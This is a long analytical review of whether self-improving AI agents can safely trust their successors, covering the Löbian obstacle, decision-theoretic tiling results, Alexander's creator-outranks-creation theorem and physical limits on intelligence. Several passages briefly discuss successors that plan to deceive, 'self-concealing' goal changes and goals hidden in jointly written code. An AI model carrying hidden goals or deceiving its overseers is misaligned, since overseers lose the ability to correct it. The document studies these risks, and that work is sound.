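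This method works well for a program that only checks proofs. But an agent that acts in the world might damage the computer holding its protected code, or want to move to a machine of a different design. The method assumes a boundary between the agent's thinking and the rest of the world, and a self-improving agent may have reason and opportunity to cross it.

### The procrastination paradox

Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox shows what could go wrong if agents trusted each other's proofs without limit. It involves an endless line of agents, one for each time step, who all want a button pressed at some point but don't care when. Each agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will.

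The first agent reasons that the second will either press the button or leave it alone after proving that a later agent will press it. Because the first agent trusts the second agent's proofs, it concludes that somebody will press the button later in either case, and leaves the button alone. The second agent reasons in the same way about the third, and so on forever. As a result, no agent ever presses the button, even though each has proved that a later one will.

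A theory that allowed this much trust would therefore prove something false. Agents that use ordinary arithmetic avoid the mistake because the Löbian obstacle stops the first agent from concluding that the second agent's proofs are true. Since the obstacle prevents an error here, a good solution can't simply remove it.

The paradox arises only if the line of agents is endless and delay doesn't make the goal less valuable. If there are only 100 agents, the last one has no successor to rely on, so it presses the button. If each step of delay reduces the value of pressing by 10 per cent, the first agent gets 1 by pressing and at most 0.9 by waiting, so it presses. Discounting helps here, although it causes trouble for Tětek and colleagues' agents, which choose slightly badly. Even a small chance that each successor will fail to press can make waiting a bad choice.

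Some researchers find it hard to take the paradox seriously, since many methods of reasoning break down in infinite cases that may never arise. Others reply that a person sees at once that somebody has to press the button, so a model that leaves this out doesn't capture how people reason. Discounting also misrepresents some goals, because someone who wants a good civilisation to last forever may not accept any fixed number of years as almost as good.

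### Whether anyone has to solve this in advance

In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Christiano questions whether researchers need to solve the problem of stable self-improvement before they have human-level AI. Suppose an agent shares people's values and estimates things as well as people do. It can estimate the expected value of building a successor just as it estimates other quantities. Its estimate may be wrong, but it won't be predictably too high or too low. Researchers will therefore probably solve the problem on the way to building such an agent, and if they don't, they can have the agent work on it.

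Christiano also doubts that proof is the right model of trust. People trust their own reasoning because of its record, much as they might trust a wise colleague, rather than because they have an axiom that it is sound. They change their minds when they learn more. If an agent learns that it gives a statement Y a probability of 49 per cent, and also that Y is true, it should start believing Y. An agent can treat its own judgment as strong evidence without accepting that everything it believes is true, so Christiano doesn't expect results like Gödel's to be especially troublesome for such an agent.

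One reason to want proofs is that small risks add up over a long series of changes. To have a 99 per cent chance of surviving a billion independent changes, a machine would need to keep the risk of each to about 1 in 100 billion. Christiano thinks "tens" of changes is more realistic. Ten improvements of 30 per cent each multiply efficiency by almost 14, and by then the machine's better design ability has made the earlier work obsolete. For a 99 per cent chance of surviving ten changes, the risk of each can be as high as about 1 in 1,000. Saving up small changes until they add up to 30 per cent would slow the work by less than a quarter.

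Older versions could also watch newer ones at work. Christiano worries most about self-concealing mistakes. Such a mistake would have to change what the new version was trying to achieve while leaving its behavior almost exactly as intended. He thinks programmers can avoid this kind of mistake much more easily than mistakes in general.

One reply is that AI may become good at design before it is good at judging designs. A system that specialises in mathematics and computer science might do most of the work of building its successors before it could reason as well as people do about the risks. Bostrom has called this a competence gap. Christiano accepts that abilities may develop unevenly, but he would be surprised if an AI could understand why it was so capable but not why it wanted the right things, especially with people there to explain.

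Fallenstein, in *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, accepts much of Christiano's argument. Suppose people can build an agent that shares their values, reasons as well as they do about computers and the outside world, and has a clean design that they understand. Fallenstein thinks this agent could probably make ten or twenty improvements to itself safely, with each version checking the next one's reasoning and shutting it down if it starts planning to deceive. Twenty improvements of 30 per cent each would make the agent about 190 times as efficient. It could then look for a way of reasoning that is reliable enough for a much longer and more radical series of changes.

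Fallenstein is less sure that people could know they had built the right first agent. They would need good reason to believe that it was pursuing the intended goals and that its reasoning would remain reliable on problems unlike any in its tests. They couldn't find out by running a hundred intelligence explosions and counting how many go well. Yudkowsky had suggested instead having the agent prove fifty interesting theorems and asking leading mathematicians to judge the proofs. Fallenstein objected that this doesn't test how the agent would handle an ontological crisis, and Yudkowsky largely came to agree.

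People cope with many situations that their ancestors never met, but other generally intelligent agents might not. Evolution is very good at producing robust systems, such as trees that survive holes in their trunks. Fallenstein points out that human reasoning may be robust because evolution selected for robustness, so a machine that does as well as people on tests might still fail in strange circumstances where people wouldn't.

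This is why Fallenstein wants something like formal proof for decisions where a mistake would be catastrophic. An AI that needs a database program could use informal judgment to choose its methods, then prove that the finished program meets its specification. Proof helps less when the agent has to invent new axioms or decide which theory to trust. Christiano doesn't see such a special role for proofs even in critical decisions. They mainly disagree about whether people can recognise a trustworthy first agent, and a solution to the Löbian obstacle wouldn't settle that.

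A contributor to the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* concedes that it is "neither obvious nor certain" that work on Löb's theorem brings safe AI closer. The contributor still defends the work, arguing that few problems are stated precisely enough to study and that people learn about self-modification by working on one that is.

### Trust as a matter of expected value

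Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't prove that agents who reason with probabilities would trust their successors. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch proofs that some of these agents would. They say that one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other, a definition that doesn't refer to proof. The second agent can be a later version of the first, so an agent's way of deciding tiles if its earlier selves trust its later selves.

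Many ways of deciding fail this test. Suppose Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that always pays on heads gains $45 on average. But once an ordinary agent sees heads, paying would only lose it $10, so it refuses. If it had the chance before the toss, it would rewrite itself to pay on heads.

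Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, is meant to avoid such regrets. An agent that follows it takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. In Omega's game, it pays the $10 without having to rewrite itself.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues prove that the agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification if outcomes depend only on its behaviour, because it could directly choose any behaviour a modification would produce. The proof is simple because the agent settles everything in advance, but this breaks the Vingean principle by leaving later selves nothing to work out.

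Another version chooses each action separately, which can cause the agent to coordinate badly with itself. Suppose it will choose between a red and a green button twice, and the second time it will remember the rules but not its first choice. It wins $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that it chooses red the other time, the expected value of red is $3.50 and that of green is $3, so it chooses red. It would gain by modifying itself to choose green both times.

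Demski and colleagues therefore have to assume such problems away. Their main theorem is that an agent that chooses each action separately never strictly prefers to modify itself, given five assumptions:

- Each modification fixes the agent's response to exactly one other situation, and can't trigger further modifications.
- Fixing a response in this way is worth the same as giving that response by choice.
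- The agent's best response to one situation remains the best when it takes into account what it does in another.
- The agent knows the rule by which it will decide, though it needn't know what the rule will recommend.
- The agent doesn't underestimate how good its later choice will be.

For example, a chess player could commit today to answering a certain opening with a certain move, or it could wait and look for the best move when the opening comes up. If it expects the move it finds later to be at least as good as any it could commit to now, committing won't look better than waiting. But if it expects its later choice to win 60 per cent of games, when it would actually find a move that wins 90 per cent, it will prefer to commit to a familiar move that wins 70 per cent.

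Demski and colleagues admit that the last assumption is strong and consider it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. It is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The theorem also covers only strict preferences, so an agent might still make a modification that it considers exactly as good as leaving itself unchanged.

In these theorems, the later self decides by the same rule and has the same underlying beliefs as the earlier one. The theorems therefore give conditions under which an agent would choose not to modify itself, but don't show that it would recognise and approve a better reasoner. A builder that wants a more capable successor needs that result as well. Demski and colleagues hope to extend the theorems to agents that are still working out the consequences of what they know, using logical induction, the betting market that Taylor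 used as a model. Early prices in such a market can be almost anything, so an agent shouldn't bind itself to whatever it would have wanted at the start. Demski and colleagues suggest conditions that might solve this problem, but haven't proved that those conditions work.

### Agents without perfect foresight

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* (2026) extends the main theorem to agents that misjudge their later choices. If the agent underestimates the value of its later choice by at most ε, and the other assumptions hold exactly, then no modification looks more than ε better to it than leaving itself alone. The chess player in the example underestimates the value of its later choice by 30 percentage points, so it could be tempted by a modification that looks up to 30 points better.

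The paper then considers an agent that repeatedly faces the same kinds of choice and learns from the results. Under further conditions on how it learns, its average preference for modifying itself falls to zero over time. An average can fall to zero even if large mistakes continue. For example, an agent that makes a mistake of size 1 only at steps 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 has an average mistake of 0.004 after 1,000 steps, but its last mistake is as large as its first. This is acceptable if the agent can recover from each mistake, but much less reassuring if one bad modification could be permanent.

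The basic version of the result also requires some independence between what the agent does in different situations. An agent can avoid this requirement by committing to keep trying every combination of ordinary actions, though more and more rarely. It can test an irreversible modification without making it, by choosing to behave the same way and seeing how well that works. But this assumes that each combination gives the same average reward whenever the agent tries it. An agent can't learn this way if it gets only one chance or if its experiments might destroy it.

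The proofs assume a single set of learned beliefs, which is the most important remaining gap for an agent that wants to build a successor. In them, a modification changes one response of an agent that otherwise carries on as before. If the successor learned its own estimates, the builder would have to compare two sets of beliefs, and *Tiling Without Omniscience* leaves this as an open question. The paper suggests that the builder could tell its successor which comparisons matter and how to learn about them, without trying to predict what the successor will do.

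### Changes that carry their own proofs

Nada Amin proposes a more practical use for proofs in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026). Amin notes that programmers have built systems that can inspect and rewrite themselves for decades, but largely gave up on the most flexible ones because nobody could reason about what they would do. Amin argues that these systems are worth another look because programs that check proofs are becoming practical on a large scale, and language models can propose changes together with proofs that the changes are acceptable.

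Amin divides such a system into a substrate (the program that may change), a proposer (which suggests changes) and a gate (which admits a change only with the required evidence). The gate should be small and mechanical. Nobody has to trust the proposer, which could be a person, a language model or a search program. Fallenstein had mentioned a similar division between a part that suggests changes and a part that verifies them.

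In Amin's working example, the substrate is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. It reads the first item in a list as an instruction and applies it to the rest, so (+ 1 2) gives 3. At first (2 3 4) has no meaning, because 2 isn't an instruction. One proposed change would treat a list that starts with a number as a multiplication, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The proposer supplies a proof that all programs that already worked will still give the same results, and the gate accepts the change. Another proposal would double every numerical result. (+ 1 2) would then give 6 instead of 3, so no valid proof exists and the gate rejects the change.

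The system can also change a gate's rules, but only through another gate one level up, and it can change that gate's rules only from the level above it. As in Milawa, some part always stays fixed while the rest changes, and in Amin's system that part is the program that checks the proofs. The system never has to prove that its own proof checker is sound, so it doesn't overcome the Löbian obstacle.

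Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so a builder could use a simple gate to approve changes from a far more intelligent proposer whose reasoning the builder can't follow. But the gate can refuse a harmful change only if the change violates a precisely stated property. In the example, that property is that old programs keep giving the same results, which doesn't guarantee that the new system is more capable. A builder that wanted its successor to share its goals would also have to state those goals in a form the gate could check, and would need a proof about how the successor will behave in a world the builder can describe only approximately.

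## A theorem that a lone creator outranks what it creates

Before handing over to a successor, a cautious builder might want to know the successor's whole program and to know that everything the successor believes is true. Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, argues that a builder that knows both must be more intelligent than its successor, on a particular measure of mathematical knowledge. If each successor has the same knowledge about the one it builds, intelligence falls at every step and the line must eventually end.

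### Naming ordinals with programs

The measure uses ordinals, which continue the whole numbers past infinity. The first ordinal after all the whole numbers is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on.

Alexander starts from the idea that a machine as capable as people should be able to write other machines that capable. He models this ability with a class of programs he calls notations. A program is a notation if everything it prints is a notation. Requiring only that a program print programs would be too weak, because the printed programs might do nothing, and requiring it to print program-printing programs would just move the problem one step later. A program that prints nothing is automatically a notation, and all other notations are built up from there. A program that prints only itself isn't a notation, because its chain of printed programs never reaches one that prints nothing.

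Each notation stands for an ordinal, which is the smallest one greater than the ordinals of everything it prints.

| Program | What it prints | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| End | Nothing | 0 |
| Print "End" | The notation for 0 | 1 |
| Print "Print 'End'" | The notation for 1 | 2 |
| A loop that prints "End", then adds another print command each time round | Notations for 0, 1, 2, 3, … | ω |
| Print the program in the row above | The notation for ω | ω + 1 |

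The loop is only a few lines long, but it prints notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on without stopping. No whole number is greater than all of these, so the loop stands for ω. If the loop starts from the notation for ω instead of from "End", it prints notations for ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and stands for ω·2. Repeating this step gives ω·3, then ω·4, and so on, and a program that writes all of these programs stands for ω².

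Anyone who knows one of these tricks can keep repeating it, so getting much higher takes a new idea. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* conjectures that each new idea requires more intelligence than the ones before.

An agent's rank is based on the list it would produce if ordered to spend eternity listing every program that it knows to be a notation. The rank is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal with a notation on that list. An agent that could list only the notations for whole numbers would have rank ω.

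On this scale, steady gains can continue forever without passing every level. Agents that rank 1, 2, 3 and so on never reach ω, although each is a full step above the last. An agent ranked ω could therefore design better and better machines forever, and all of them would rank below it. Chalmers's argument that gains of at least δ eventually pass any level works only if intelligence is measured in ordinary numbers.

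### Why no agent reaches the top

Take any truthful agent, meaning one that knows only true things, and let Q be a program that prints the list of programs the agent knows to be notations. Everything on the list is a notation, so Q is a notation too. Q stands for a greater ordinal than anything on the list, so Q can't be on it. The agent therefore doesn't know that Q is a notation, and no truthful agent can recognize every notation.

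The agent would rank higher if somebody told it about Q. So every truthful agent has a possible superior on this measure, but the extra fact has to come from outside the agent's own knowledge.

### The proof

Suppose a truthful agent X creates a truthful agent Y, and X knows Y's code and knows that Y is truthful. Alexander shows as follows that X ranks above Y.

1. Y is a computer program, so some program P prints exactly the list that Y would produce.
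2. X can write P. It takes a general program that simulates any given agent making its list, and pastes in Y's code.
3. X knows that Y is truthful, so it knows that everything P prints is a notation.
4. X therefore knows that P is a notation.
5. X ranks above every notation it knows, including P. But P's ordinal is the same as Y's rank, since each is the smallest ordinal greater than everything on Y's list. So X ranks above Y.

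For example, if Y can list only the notations for whole numbers, Y's rank is ω. X then knows that P, which prints all of them, is a notation for ω, so X's rank is higher than ω.

X only has to write P, not run it, so the argument holds even if X lacks the computing power to simulate Y. In the same way, a programmer who sees that a program doubles every whole number before printing it knows, without running the program, that it prints only even numbers.

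The theorem also applies to an agent that rewrites itself, with the old version as X and the new one as Y. Choosing a design at random doesn't avoid the limit. If X doesn't know which of several designs it has built, it can be sure the result is truthful only if it knows that all of them are, and then they all rank below X.

A decreasing sequence of ordinals can't go on forever, so neither can a line of agents in which each creates the next in this way. Alexander compares this to the Knight–Darwin law in biology, according to which no line of organisms can continue forever with only one parent in each generation. Even a plant that normally fertilises itself may occasionally cross with another, for instance when a storm damages the part that shields its pollen.

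X has to know that Y's beliefs are true, and a consistent theory can still be wrong about whether some program is a notation. So Fallenstein's endless sequence of theories, in which each proves the next consistent, is not a counterexample. Alexander adds that other endless chains of theories exist only in languages too weak for the agents in the theorem.

### How much the assumptions exclude

The agents in the theorem know every consequence of what they know. People, by contrast, can know the rules of chess without knowing the best move in every position, even though the rules determine it. Because X already knows all the consequences of its knowledge, Y can't help by thinking faster or by finding a proof X missed. A real builder would often want a successor for those reasons.

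*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* suggests applying the theorem to more realistic agents by ordering them to list the facts they know and then cutting off all their senses, so that they have nothing else to do. Some agents might refuse or make mistakes, and the theorem doesn't cover those.

The measure also covers only mathematical knowledge. If two programs mechanically derive every consequence of their axioms, the one with much stronger true axioms can rank far higher, although neither is cleverer and both may be useless at everything else. Alexander accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions and that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for this one. He defends the measure by arguing that a general AI should be able to attempt any well-defined task, including the one the measure uses.

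*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* also proves that no endless line of agents can exist in which each knows the code and truthfulness of the next. This result stands even if the paper's measure of intelligence is rejected, because its statement doesn't involve intelligence. The agents need to know little about ordinals, only that a program is an ordinal notation if everything it prints is one.

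The most demanding assumption is that the creator is certain about its successor. Gödel thought that a creator must know all of its creatures' properties because it gave them those properties. But somebody can write a program without knowing everything that follows from it. A company that trains a language model has its complete code, including billions of learned numbers, and still doesn't know that everything the model will ever assert about mathematics is true. A creator may therefore succeed in making its successor truthful without knowing that it has.

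A successor that believes only true things could have almost any final goal, so even if all the theorem's conditions were met, the creator would still have to check whether the successor shared its creator's goals.

### Ways to build a better successor

The theorem allows Y to be faster than X and better at practical tasks. Alexander thinks that such successors' knowledge must still eventually degenerate unless they get outside help. He compares this to a mathematical game in which a hydra seems to grow as a player cuts off its heads, but always dies in the end.

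The decline in rank could take so long that it never matters. The theorem allows an agent of rank ω² to have a successor of rank ω·1,000,000, which could have one of rank ω·999,999, and so on for a million generations. The first successor could also have had rank ω·1,000,000,000, so the theorem sets no fixed limit on the number of generations. As their ranks fall, the agents lose only knowledge about enormous ordinals, which most goals don't require, so they could still become steadily better at, for example, curing diseases.

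Two creators can also work together. Suppose X writes one part of Y's code, another agent writes the rest, and each keeps its part secret. If they trust each other, both may have reason to trust Y, but neither knows its whole program. Neither can then write P, so the proof fails at the second step, and Y may outrank them both. Alexander adds that this may not help much if a single agent created both of them, because that agent would still outrank Y if it could work out Y's code and truthfulness from what it knew about the two creators.

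Secrecy makes it harder for creators to pass on their goals. If neither creator can read the whole program, neither can check it for a goal the other has hidden. Two parts that work well separately may also fail when combined, for example if one outputs distances in metres and the other treats them as feet.

Alexander suggests that this result could affect how people develop AI. Those who want robust AI systems might create many different kinds that can collaborate on new ones. People who worry about losing control might instead limit the variety, or even create only one AI, so that it has no others to collaborate with. This would be a weak safeguard, since a single AI could still build a successor without being certain that the successor was truthful.

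A successor might also learn from the world after its creator builds it. For example, a mathematics professor whom it has good reason to trust might tell it that a certain program is a notation for an ordinal its creator never knew. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* replies that at any moment the successor has made only finitely many observations, so someone could tell the creator what they were, and the theorem would then apply again.

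This reply doesn't show that the creator outranks its successor if nobody tells the creator what the successor has learned. The creator may have shut down long before, or may still be running with no access to the professor. Even if it learns everything the successor has observed, it would still have to know that the successor drew only true conclusions. So the theorem gives little reason to doubt that a successor could surpass its creator by learning things the creator never had the chance to learn.

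### Accepting a successor without certainty

An agent that knows its own code can print an exact copy of itself, which has the same rank. If the agent also knew that the copy was truthful, then by the theorem, it would outrank the copy. That is impossible, so the agent can't know that its copy is truthful.

The copy knows exactly what the original knows, so an agent that knows its own code can't know that it is truthful either. The logician William Reinhardt had already proved in 1985 that an idealised machine can't know both which program it is and that everything it believes is true, though it might know one or the other.

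As with the Löbian obstacle, the copy is no less reliable than the original. A line of lone creators has to end only if each one insists on knowing that its successor is truthful. An agent that accepts copies without knowing this can go on making them forever, with no fall in rank.

An agent that drops this requirement may be able to build a successor that outranks it. Suppose X gives its successor everything X knows, plus the claim that Q, the program that prints X's list, is a notation. If everything on X's list is a notation, the claim is true and the successor outranks X. If the claim is false, X's list already contained a mistake, so X was never truthful. X can't be certain that the claim is true, but it may have good evidence if it has listed notations for years and nobody has found an error. Christiano thinks people trust their own reasoning in this way, based on its record.

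*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also gives up exact self-verification. It concludes that formal limits restrict self-improvement but don't rule it out. According to the paper, a system that examines and improves itself may get ever closer to the best possible design but will never reach it.

### Bringsjord's argument from classes of machine

The AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord argued in 2012 that the theory of computation rules out an intelligence explosion. In a reply to critics, Chalmers summarises the argument using two classes of machine. M2 contains ordinary computers with as much time and memory as they need. M3, the higher class, contains machines that could solve problems no ordinary program can, such as determining whether any given program will ever finish. Bringsjord argues that no machine in M2 can create one in M3, so a line of AI systems that starts in M2 will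 never get beyond it.

Alexander's limit applies to agents that are all ordinary programs, and it depends on what each creator knows about its successor. Bringsjord's limit would apply whatever the creator knew, but it prevents only a move from one class to another.

Chalmers replies that an intelligence explosion doesn't require such a move. If humans are in M2, then M2 contains mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human is near the top of it. This seems decisive against the argument, because a machine could be vastly better than people at science and engineering without being able to solve a problem that no program can solve.

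It also isn't clear that a machine can't create one of a higher class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, which Bringsjord co-wrote, says that a linear-bounded automaton can't create a Turing machine. A linear-bounded automaton is a simple computer whose memory can grow only in proportion to the length of its input, while a Turing machine has unlimited memory. But the full design of a Turing machine that can run any program fits on a page, and even a very limited computer could print that page. It couldn't supply the unlimited memory or do all the work of the machine it had described.

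Chalmers makes a related point about M3. The theory of computation limits what a machine can do using its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no program can imitate, an ordinary AI might be able to observe them and direct the construction of a machine that uses them. Nobody knows whether such processes exist. If they don't, nobody can build an M3 machine, so being unable to create one puts an AI at no disadvantage.

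In an interview for Mind Matters News' *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve* (2022), Bringsjord said that people who believe in an intelligence explosion can appeal only to speed, and that speed isn't intelligence. He pointed out that nobody thinks Picasso was a better painter than Rembrandt because he worked faster. Speed doesn't affect how good a painting is, but it matters for the many goals that have deadlines, such as forecasting a storm before it arrives.

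Bringsjord's second argument is that humans are already in M3, so AI in M2 can never match them. Chalmers finds little reason to believe this, and thinks that attempts to prove it from Gödel's theorems fail. In the interview with Mind Matters News, Bringsjord gave another reason, that mathematicians reason about infinite objects while algorithms must be finite. But a finite program can represent an infinite object, as the short loop for ω does, and a finite proof can establish facts about one.

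Bringsjord also challenged his opponents to produce an AI that makes meaningful contributions to mathematics, and said that none ever had. AI has since made such contributions, including GPT-5.4 Pro's solution to a mathematical problem.

Even if humans turned out to be in M3, Chalmers sees little reason to think that AI would have to stay in M2. Human brains would then depend on natural processes that no program can imitate, but engineers might be able to use the same processes in a machine.

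## Limits set by physics, computation and the world

Any successor has to run on a real machine with limited memory, energy and time. In a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, transcribed as *Is (Artificial) Intelligence Unbounded?*, Christiano points out that some program is the best possible for a fixed amount of computation. This is true because only finitely many programs can run within that limit, so at least one of them must perform as well as or better than all the others.

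A computer with room for a program of only 3 bits can hold eight different programs, from 000 to 111. If each one runs for a minute on the same tasks and is given a score, one program will score highest, or several will tie for the highest score. The same reasoning applies to a computer with M bits of memory, because it can start in at most 2^M different ways. With a gigabyte of memory, M is 8 billion, and the number of programs is still finite, though it has about 2.4 billion digits.

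A mind that already ran the best program for its machine could improve only by getting a better machine.

Foresight Institute's *Intelligence and the Chinese Room* argues that there is also a limit to how much intelligence a program can get from each operation. It uses philosopher John Searle's image of a person in a room who carries out an AI program by hand, perhaps a quadrillion times more slowly than a computer would. If better software could always get more intelligence from each operation, the person could eventually hold a conversation in real time. The essay treats this as clearly impossible.

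For some tasks, such a limit is easy to prove. Finding the largest of a million numbers takes at least 999,999 comparisons, because each of the other numbers must turn out smaller in at least one comparison. Not every well-defined problem has an optimal algorithm, though the essay suggests otherwise. The computer scientist Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that for some problems, every program can be replaced by another that is much faster on all but a few inputs. But only finitely many of those programs fit in a given memory, so this doesn't conflict with Christiano's point.

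Christiano thinks there is probably no smartest program if computation and program length are unlimited. But he thinks there is a best possible way to behave for a particular goal in a particular place in the world. Working it out would probably involve simulating every universe the agent might be in, and he guesses that the time required would grow doubly exponentially. Such growth is so fast (2 to the power of 2¹⁰ is already about 10³⁰⁸) that no physical machine could behave this well.

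### Energy, heat and distance

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 K, a warm room, this comes to

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A human brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so that power is enough for at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second.

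Rough estimates put the number of signals that pass between the brain's cells at up to 10¹⁵ per second. Nobody knows how many erasures are needed to do the work of one signal. If it took a thousand, a 20-watt machine at Landauer's limit could do about 7,000 times as much as a brain. Starting from the brain's efficiency, a line of machines that each did 10 per cent more per joule than the last, like the generations in Chalmers's example, would reach the limit in about 93 generations. After that, they would need more power to do more. The Sun's whole output could power about 10⁴⁷ erasures per second at the limit.

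Cooling a machine from 300 K to 3 K would cut the minimum energy needed to erase a bit by a factor of 100. But a refrigerator uses at least as much energy as this saves, so a lower temperature reduces total energy use only where the surroundings are already cold, as in deep space.

Distance limits how quickly the parts of a mind can work together. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres per second, so they take about a millisecond to cross 10 centimetres of brain. Light could cross a machine 300 kilometres wide in the same time. A machine as wide as the Earth's orbit would have far more room for hardware, but a message would take more than 16 minutes to cross it. Each part could still work quickly, but coordination between distant parts would be slow.

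Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and a computer doesn't have to erase much. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, so the gate has lost information. A reversible gate avoids this. One such gate takes inputs a and b and outputs a, along with a bit that shows whether a and b differ, so b can be recovered. In 1973, the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps. It keeps a record of its work, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards to clear the record.

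Reversible computing would remove only one of the main physical ceilings.

| Limit | Size | Would reversible computing lift it? |
|---|---|---|
| Heat from erasing a bit | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K | Yes, except for bits the machine still has to erase, for instance when it corrects errors |
| Changes of state per second | About 6 × 10³³ for each joule of energy in the machine | No |
| Speed of signals | 30 centimetres per nanosecond | No |
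| Number of programs that fit in M bits | 2^M | No, and reversible programs often need extra memory |

The second row comes from quantum mechanics. It is so far beyond any existing computer that it has no practical effect at present.

### Worlds that resist prediction

More computation helps a mind much less if the information it needs is unavailable. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos severely limits some kinds of prediction, because small uncertainties in a chaotic system grow exponentially. Weather is the standard example: after about 10 days, detailed forecasts become less accurate than a guess based on the local historical climate.

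Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 1. If the first measurements are accurate to about a thousandth, the forecast lasts 10 days. Measurements a thousand times as accurate extend it to 20 days. Better instruments and faster computers help, but each extra day requires twice the accuracy, and quantum uncertainty eventually prevents any further improvement.

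Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence could still predict averages and other statistics of many chaotic systems, and might find patterns people have missed. They also suggest that chaos in the brain could make people harder to manipulate, although they don't know how much this chaos affects behaviour.

Commenters replied that an intelligent agent doesn't have to predict everything it deals with. People can't forecast next month's weather, but they can build a roof to keep the rain out. A good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it. Sensitivity to small changes can help an agent that keeps watching and correcting, since a tiny push at the right time may have a large effect. But control is harder if another agent is pushing back, and it is lost when the corrections stop.

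One commenter imagines an AI that can do whatever 10 trillion unusually clever people could do working together at 100 times human speed. Chaos would still prevent it from forecasting the weather a year ahead, but it would be far more capable than humanity. This seems a good answer to anyone who thinks chaos shows that humans are near the limit of intelligence.

### How far experts fall short

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala (2016) asks how far AI could surpass human experts. Sotala responds to the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that uncertainty builds up so fast that, beyond some point, extra computation doesn't improve decisions.

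Research on expertise partly supports Lawrence. People become experts by learning which features of a situation matter, which requires a predictable subject and clear feedback. Weather forecasters and chess masters have both and perform well. Stockbrokers and parole officers often don't, and in one review of professions they performed badly despite their experience. In a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, experts' long-range political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. An AI might face the same difficulty, because it also needs regularities to learn from.

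Tetlock's later forecasting tournament is evidence that forecasting has more room to improve. Participants answered questions such as whether Greece would stay in the European Union until a certain date. The best of them, called superforecasters, mostly had no special knowledge of the subjects, yet they outperformed professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. Their forecasts 300 days ahead were as accurate as other participants' forecasts 100 days ahead.

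Tetlock used a score on which 0 is perfect and constant 50–50 guesses earn 0.5. The last column shows the probability a forecaster would have to assign to the correct answer every time to earn each score.

| Forecasters | Score | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Other participants, first year | 0.37 | 57% |
| Superforecasters, first year | 0.25 | 65% |
| Superforecasters, second year | 0.07 | 81% |

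Ordinary forecasters were therefore far from the best possible performance on these questions. The results don't show how much better a machine could do. An error of 0.07 can fall by at most 0.07, and some of it may be unavoidable. There may be more room for improvement on questions that superforecasters find difficult, unless nobody could answer them.

Sotala concludes that the limits on prediction are real but don't put a meaningful upper bound on what AI could do in practice. He also finds no good reason to rule out an AI becoming a major power within days or weeks. The second conclusion depends on more than AI's potential to outperform human experts, because the AI would also have to gather the information it lacks.

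### Slow experiments and finished games

A trial that tests whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years, however clever the researchers are. If a research project alternates between 30 days of thinking and 30 days of growing cells, an AI that did all the thinking instantly would only double the project's speed. To speed the project up further, the AI would have to learn more from each experiment, run several at once, or find a substitute such as a simulation.

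Those options could make a large difference. People who test 64 possible causes one at a time may need 64 experiments, but six are enough if each experiment rules out half of the remaining causes. Even so, if each experiment takes 30 days, six in a row take about six months.

In other tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, people or programs have already reached the ceiling. Draughts, or checkers, is much harder, but in 2007 a team of computer scientists proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so no future mind can do better than a draw against a perfect opponent. The ceiling may be higher if the goal is to beat people as often as possible. A future mind might win more of those games than existing programs do, because two players who never make a losing move can differ in how well they set traps.

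### Problems with no known shortcut

Some problems are fully predictable and need no experiments, but seem to take too much computation to solve. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but Fortnow writes that nobody knows a significantly faster way to find one than trying all the groups. A network of 1,000 people contains more than 10²⁶³ groups of 300. A computer that used the Sun's entire power output and checked one group per erasure would need more than 10²¹⁵ seconds to try them all.

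Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, in that a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all. Nobody knows whether such a method exists, which is the P versus NP question. If there isn't one, even a vastly more intelligent mind will find some cases of these problems too hard.

For a few problems, mathematicians have proved that no fast method exists. One is deciding who can force a win from any given position in a version of chess played on boards of every size. The time any program needs for this grows faster than any fixed power of the board's size.

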